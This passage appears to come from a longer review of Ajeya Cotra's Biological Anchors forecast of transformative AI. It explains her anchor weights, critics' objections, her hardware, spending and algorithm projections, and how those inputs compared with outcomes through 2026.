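### The weights

Each anchor gives a probability distribution for the least computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The anchor's weight is the probability Cotra assigns to the true amount falling in the range that distribution predicts.

| Anchor | Median requirement | Weight | Running total |
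|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None is enough | above the evolution anchor | 10% | 100% |

Cotra gives short horizons a weight of 20 percent and long horizons 15 percent. Epoch AI's guide reverses these figures, but only Cotra's version fits her statement that the weights of the three anchors that require the least compute add up to about 35 percent.

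She worked partly from the top down. She was about 90 percent confident that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than animals perform in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish-like creatures. She could understand someone who put the chance that this amount would not be enough at 25 percent, but not at 50.

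Cotra gave about 80 percent of the weight to the long-horizon anchor or those requiring less compute, calling long horizons a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. A developer who found any shortcut around year-long feedback would need less compute. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she thought such shortcuts could plausibly reduce the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, and less plausibly by five or six.

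To combine the anchors, Cotra multiplies each distribution by its weight and adds the results:

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the requirement on a logarithmic scale, $p_i$ is the distribution for anchor *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. The six weights sum to 0.9. For the remaining 0.1, Cotra assumes in her calculation that TAI does not arrive this century.

The three anchors with the lowest compute requirements have a combined weight of 35 percent, and the medium-horizon anchor raises the running total to 65 percent, so the median falls about halfway through that anchor, near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This is approximate, because the distributions are wide and overlap, but it explains Scott Alexander's remark in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. That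 holds for the median, but the chance that TAI is affordable early comes largely from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and would shrink without them.

### Other weights, and whether to mix at all

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of Cotra's report, put 30 percent on short horizons, 40 percent on medium and 10 percent on long. He dropped the genome anchor because he saw no reason for a network with so few parameters to follow the usual scaling laws. He also doubted that even scientific research required long horizons. If a scientist needs a full working year to produce one data point, the horizon is 2,000 hours, or about 7 × 10^6 seconds. That is near the bottom of the long-horizon range, and he thought even that figure was a large overestimate.

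Shah's weights differ considerably from Cotra's but give almost the same median requirement. His short horizons cover the first 30 percent of the probability and his medium horizons cover the next 40 percent, so the median again falls near the middle of the medium-horizon range. Cotra's own aggressive forecast changes the median more, because it puts 50 percent on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together, which lowers the median towards the top of the short-horizon range.

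David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to averaging the anchors. He wrote that they contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same quantity. To combine uncertain measurements of one quantity, he argued, one should multiply their distributions and rescale the result. If two equally precise measurements put the requirement at 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, averaging leaves two separate peaks, while multiplying gives a single, narrower peak at about 3 × 10^34, even if neither measurement made that value likely.

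Several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about which kind of training will work first. Short and long horizons cannot both describe the successful run that uses the least compute, so multiplying their distributions would produce an estimate that neither hypothesis supports. The readers are right about the mathematics, given what Cotra's weights mean.

Roodman mainly wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, by multiplying or otherwise. He came to favour a single model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a network learns its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. At the outer level, researchers adjust the design, as evolution did, and each adjustment requires a full run of the inner level. This is close to the early reader's proposal about the genome. Roodman's model would replace several of Cotra's weights with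 one question researchers could study, namely how many full training runs it takes to find a good design.

### Whether brains can date machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is a series of imaginary conversations, the first of them with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and AI would reach human level. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

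Yudkowsky blamed the fact that almost nothing was known about how much computation a mind requires at each level of knowledge about building minds. The date depends on that requirement, on how much people know, and on how much computing power is available, which Moravec could plot on a graph.

Yudkowsky also thought a machine could match a brain with less computation. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast serial processor can imitate parallel steps by running them one after another, but slow parallel parts generally can't imitate a long chain of steps. It also takes less computation for precise components to imitate noisy ones than the reverse. He argued that a single resource figure is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and asking whether human-level AI should therefore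 arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was a tool for informing timelines and putting a soft upper bound on them. He said it did not assume deep learning would be the eventual method, since a more efficient method would only bring TAI sooner. He would have taken the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with the power it used, if it had become insect-like at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure had been available. He thought computation met those conditions. He also saw good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

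A commenter replied that evolution and human research take such different paths that the computation used by one is little guide to how much the other will need. Karnofsky did not think this difference ruled out using evolution as an upper bound. An upper bound requires only that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did, which can be true however different the two are. Yudkowsky's points about serial and precise hardware support the bound, since they imply that machines can need less computation than brains.

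The bound fails if the brute-force method never works, which Yudkowsky thought likely. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender. Alexander found in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held, which favours Karnofsky's view.

But Karnofsky defends a weaker claim than Cotra makes. In a passage he quotes, she treats her probabilities as a "rough central estimate" of when TAI will arrive, after weighing reasons to think them too high or too low. A central estimate requires the biological quantities to be close to the right answer, and Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against such an estimate than against a ceiling.

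### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in December 2025 with the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He complained that Open Philanthropy had let long timelines guide its funding. He summed up his old reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that her premises were clearly false and that, if pressed for a direction, he would say her dates were too late. A respondent countered that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, for example by making a half-serious even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. If AI capable of that arrives after about 2037, Cotra's forecast will have been closer.

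Another respondent called the approach the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. He thought its weakest step was assuming that human designs lag nature by a similar factor in very different fields. The written support for this assumption was an eight-page document. He suggested comparing more artefacts and checking whether the same pattern holds for technology from 1950 or 2000. These comparisons would help test the corrections Cotra made to the brain and lifetime figures.

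Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has praised Cotra's framework for years, said he had once replaced each input in her spreadsheet with his own estimate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people do not admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. That fits Karnofsky's description of the report as a tool, but it also means that the biology does not determine a date without considerable judgement about the inputs.

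*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes Alexander's claim that the extreme anchors cancel. It compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance of helpful aliens. The two might cancel, but a prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly offset each other, but not when a guess has no connection to the answer. The author thinks the computation of individual nematodes has no such connection.

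The comparison is an unfair criticism of the evolution anchor as an upper bound, since including irrelevant worms can only raise the total. It is a fairer criticism of the 10 percent weight Cotra gives to the possibility that the requirement is near that total.

The two sides also disagree about whether the change of method that Yudkowsky expected has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* points to models that use extra computation while working out an answer, which improved results without a matching increase in training. Alexander considers this too small to count as a new paradigm, and a commenter who partly defended Cotra added that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better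 before the 2050s, and so far the first has happened.

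## From a compute requirement to a median of 2050

At 2020 prices, training with Cotra's median requirement of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost about $300 quadrillion, some 3,500 times the world's yearly output. Her median date of 2050 depends on how quickly cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms make that training affordable. Cotra spent much less time projecting these three trends than estimating the requirement. She called the projections "tentative and unstable" and expected many readers to have better numbers.

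### Cheaper computation

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, roughly what a customer got by renting a V100, an Nvidia chip, for $1 an hour and using a third of its capacity. She projected that this figure would double every 2.5 years, a compromise between two trends. Under Moore's law, which held reasonably well until the mid-2000s, it had doubled every one to two years, but from 2008 to 2018 doubling took three to four. As quoted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she thought the slower trend was more informative but did not want to extrapolate one slow decade over a period several times as long. She also thought Nvidia's new A100 chip suggested that progress was speeding up.

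She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. Moving data accounts for 70 to 80 percent of a chip's cost, according to a passage Hadshar quotes, so keeping memory closer to the arithmetic might cut the cost threefold. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones might halve the remaining cost.

In Cotra's spreadsheet, computation stops getting cheaper at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, a level it would reach in the late 2070s if FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Reaching that level would probably take something new, such as optical computing. She considered the forecast fairly solid until about 2040 and murky after that. She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought these estimates were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

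A commenter from the chip industry, writing under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, doubted the forecast for the later decades for a different reason. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so at those rates a single factory would cost the world's entire output by around 2080. Another reader replied that each new factory also produces more, which had kept the cost per chip steady, but this helps only as long as someone can afford the factory.

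### Larger budgets

Cotra projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. That meant the budget would double every six months from AlphaStar's $1 million. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run without much revenue in return.

After 2025 her budgets double every two years. She worked this out from what companies could afford. The largest AI companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times as much, and she thought one might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project this promising. By 2040, then, a company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into building a transformative model. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final run. (Going from $1 billion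 to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.)

Cotra capped spending at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3 percent a year. She compared this cap with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. With American GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, her budgets would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

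### Better algorithms

Cotra spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was the 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown that reported the 44-fold efficiency gain mentioned earlier. The study found that, across six models released between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, had halved about every 16 months. Christiano estimated halving times of 13 to 36 months from an older survey of six fields.

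She expected slower progress towards a transformative model than on ImageNet. Researchers can aim directly at an ImageNet score, but they cannot measure how little compute it would take to train a model that does not exist yet, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years and capped the total improvement. Progress is slower and the caps are lower for the anchors with low compute requirements, because those hypotheses imply less room for further reductions.

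| Anchor | Halving time | Cap on improvement | Median in 2020 | Median in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10^28 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 10^31 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10^38 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
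| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10^41 FLOP | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

The last column comes from simple arithmetic: each requirement halves on schedule from 2020 until it hits its cap.

### The year 2050, worked through

From 2020 to 2050 the number of FLOP per dollar doubles twelve times, reaching about 4 × 10^20. The spreadsheet starts from 4 × 10^17 in 2025 and allows ten doublings, which gives the same figure. American GDP grows to about $51 trillion, so the cap on spending is about $0.5 trillion. The largest affordable run is then

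$$4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP per dollar} \times 5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{dollars} = 2 \times 10^{32}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For the medium-horizon anchor, with algorithms a thousand times better, this is worth 2 × 10^35 FLOP at 2020 efficiency.

The computation available in 2050 exceeds the 2050 medians of four anchors, which together have 65 percent of the weight. The chance that training is affordable is below 65 percent because each anchor is a wide distribution. The available computation is only about seven times the medium-horizon median, so it covers perhaps a little over half of that anchor's 30 percent. Adding the 35 percent from the three anchors with lower medians gives slightly more than 50 percent.

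Cotra's own figure for 2050 is 46 or 47 percent. The difference probably arises because the trends in her spreadsheet level off gradually, while the calculation above assumes they continue at their full rate until they reach their limits. Checking this in her template requires entering her inputs first, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explained in 2022. The blank version weights all six anchors equally and assumes that algorithms don't improve.

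### From 2052 to 2050

Epoch AI reports that the full calculation gives a 10 percent chance that training is affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. The 2100 figure could not exceed 90 percent because the six anchors' weights add up to 90 percent. By 2100 the largest affordable training run would be about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, enough to cover most of the long-horizon distribution and roughly half of the evolution distribution.

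To estimate when TAI would arrive from when it would be affordable, Cotra weighed reasons for delay, including unreliable models, regulation and a collapse in funding, against cheaper routes to TAI that her calculation ignores. She thought the reasons for delay would outweigh the cheaper routes in the near term, when researchers have had little time to find those routes, so her calculated probabilities for early dates were probably too high. She expected those for late dates to be too low. She judged that the two effects roughly cancelled around the median, and she rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

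The cancellation is Cotra's judgement and isn't based on a calculation. One reader of her later update pointed out that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, a forecast without regulation will have omitted one of the largest influences on the date.

### How far the date moves

In her sensitivity analysis, Cotra put the most aggressive plausible median at about 2040 and the most conservative at about 2080, though some accounts of the draft give 2090 for the latter. She thought anything from 2 to 45 percent might be defensible for the chance of TAI by 2036.

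On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He dropped the genome anchor and weighted the other five equally. He also cut the spending cap to 0.1 percent of GDP and GDP growth to 2 percent, slowed the fall in hardware prices to one halving every 3.5 years, and used roughly the unadjusted ImageNet rate for algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some changes offset others.

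Using superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament, Hadshar got a median of about 2090, much later than Cotra's 2050. The predictions implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input. Many of the forecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra had asked what a company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model.

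According to nostalgebraist, the whole model is a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If hardware keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable. With no further improvement in hardware, Cotra's model gives a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. An improvement of about 860-fold raises this to 52 percent, and her full projection raises it to 78 percent. The probability rises by roughly six percentage points for each tenfold fall in the price of compute, about what one would expect when the estimate of the compute requirement is spread over some 20 orders of magnitude.

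In Cotra's forecast, the price of compute falls about 4,000-fold by 2050, which at the same rate accounts for about 20 of the 47 points. So nostalgebraist is right that the median depends heavily on cheaper hardware. The early dates depend on it much less, because between 2020 and 2030 the price falls only 16-fold while the budget for the largest training run rises several thousandfold.

### How the inputs have held up

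Cotra's forecast of compute prices was too cautious. Hadshar noted that by 2023, estimated FLOP per dollar had already passed both the superforecasters' forecast of 7 × 10^17 for 2024 and the 3.8 × 10^18 that Cotra had by then adopted for 2025. Critics had expected her forecast to be too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave about an 80 percent chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn also assumed slower progress in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, but withdrew the objection in 2023. The slow trend he had relied on was for 32-bit arithmetic, but machine learning mostly uses lower precision on specialised circuits, where progress had been faster than Moore's law.

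Spending came closer to Cotra's forecast. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and developers had passed that by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looked high at the time, but it was fairly close for a projection that started from $1 million. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

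The large error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander compared the forecasts with a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold. The amount of computation grew about 3.6-fold a year (it matches the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence), and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

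The single growth figure of 3.6 simplifies Cotra's forecast. Her inputs imply about sevenfold growth a year until 2025, while budgets catch up, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. If the recent pace continues, the gap between actual growth and her forecast from 2025 onwards will be wider than Alexander's comparison suggests.

### Why the ImageNet study misled

At Cotra's halving times, efficiency improves by 22 to 41 percent a year. Without her adjustment, the ImageNet study's 16-month halving time would give 68 percent, and tripling every year is a 200 percent gain. Over ten years, efficiency grows 7-fold to 32-fold at Cotra's rates, about 180-fold at the ImageNet rate, and 59,000-fold if it triples every year. Dropping her adjustment would therefore have closed only part of the gap between her rates and yearly tripling.

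The likely reason, given by Astral Codex Ten, is that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by the later years of the study, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute, while many improvements remained to be found at the frontier. Cotra had reasoned that a narrow, well-defined benchmark would exaggerate progress, so she adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction.

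Hobbhahn had suspected this in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Progress seemed faster in transformers, the kind of network behind language models, than in image recognition. He also thought Cotra's estimate missed improvements that AI itself would contribute and gains from compilers, software libraries and other tools that help programs use chips more efficiently.

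Alexander concluded that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Crox got 2030 by putting the newer numbers into Davidson's model, but that model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, so the result does not apply directly to Cotra's.

In Cotra's model the caps matter as much as the rate. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its cap, a thousandfold improvement meant to last the century, in a little over six years. The requirement would then stay at 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and simple arithmetic with her prices and budgets makes a run of that size affordable in about 2044. Her original two-year halving time gives the same date because it also reaches the cap by 2040. With the threefold rate and no cap, the date moves to about 2032. This arithmetic is eight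 years early even with her own inputs, so the difference between the dates is more informative than the dates themselves. Similarly, Hadshar found that lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years barely changed the model's output.

So Alexander's conclusion holds if "algorithmic progress" includes how far algorithms can improve. Nostalgebraist had noticed, almost in passing, that this part of the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that point has held up better than the main objection about Moore's law.

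### Fixed values for uncertain trends

Hobbhahn complained more generally that Cotra's final curve is too narrow, because she entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same point, and concludes that the report should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty about when TAI will arrive.

Wider uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as very late ones. Suppose Cotra had given even odds to algorithms doubling in efficiency every two years and to their tripling every year, with no cap. After ten years the two cases differ by 3.3 orders of magnitude, or about 20 percentage points at six points per order of magnitude. Averaging them would have added about ten points to her roughly 8 percent chance of TAI being affordable by 2030. I think this is the most useful of the technical objections, because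 it would have improved the forecast without anyone knowing which trend was wrong.

Hobbhahn's own version still used fixed values. He shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, reduced the computation a transformative model needs to run, and moved most of the weight away from the genome and evolution anchors. That gave a median of about 2036. By December 2023 he thought this was too late and had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

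### Cotra's revised dates

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15 percent to 35 percent. The main reason was her lower bar for a transformative model, described earlier.

She also corrected the 2020 price of computation. The A100, released just after she finished the report, gave two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these corrections lower the price by a factor of about 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. At the growth rates in her model, a tenfold correction brings the date forward by only two to four years, which is less than half of the change.

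Another reason was that her trends had not accounted for money flowing into research. If early AI products are profitable, companies will pay for more work on chips and algorithms, and AI may do some of that work. However, a fall in technology shares had made her less confident that there would be a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

Some readers found it odd that the new probabilities rose by almost four points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that if TAI had not arrived by the 2040s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing that amount so quickly. Her critics agreed that spending growth would slow at some point, but saw no reason to be confident that it would slow around 2040.

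In 2026 Astral Codex Ten still cited 2040 as her revised median, and guessed that her timelines had shortened further since.
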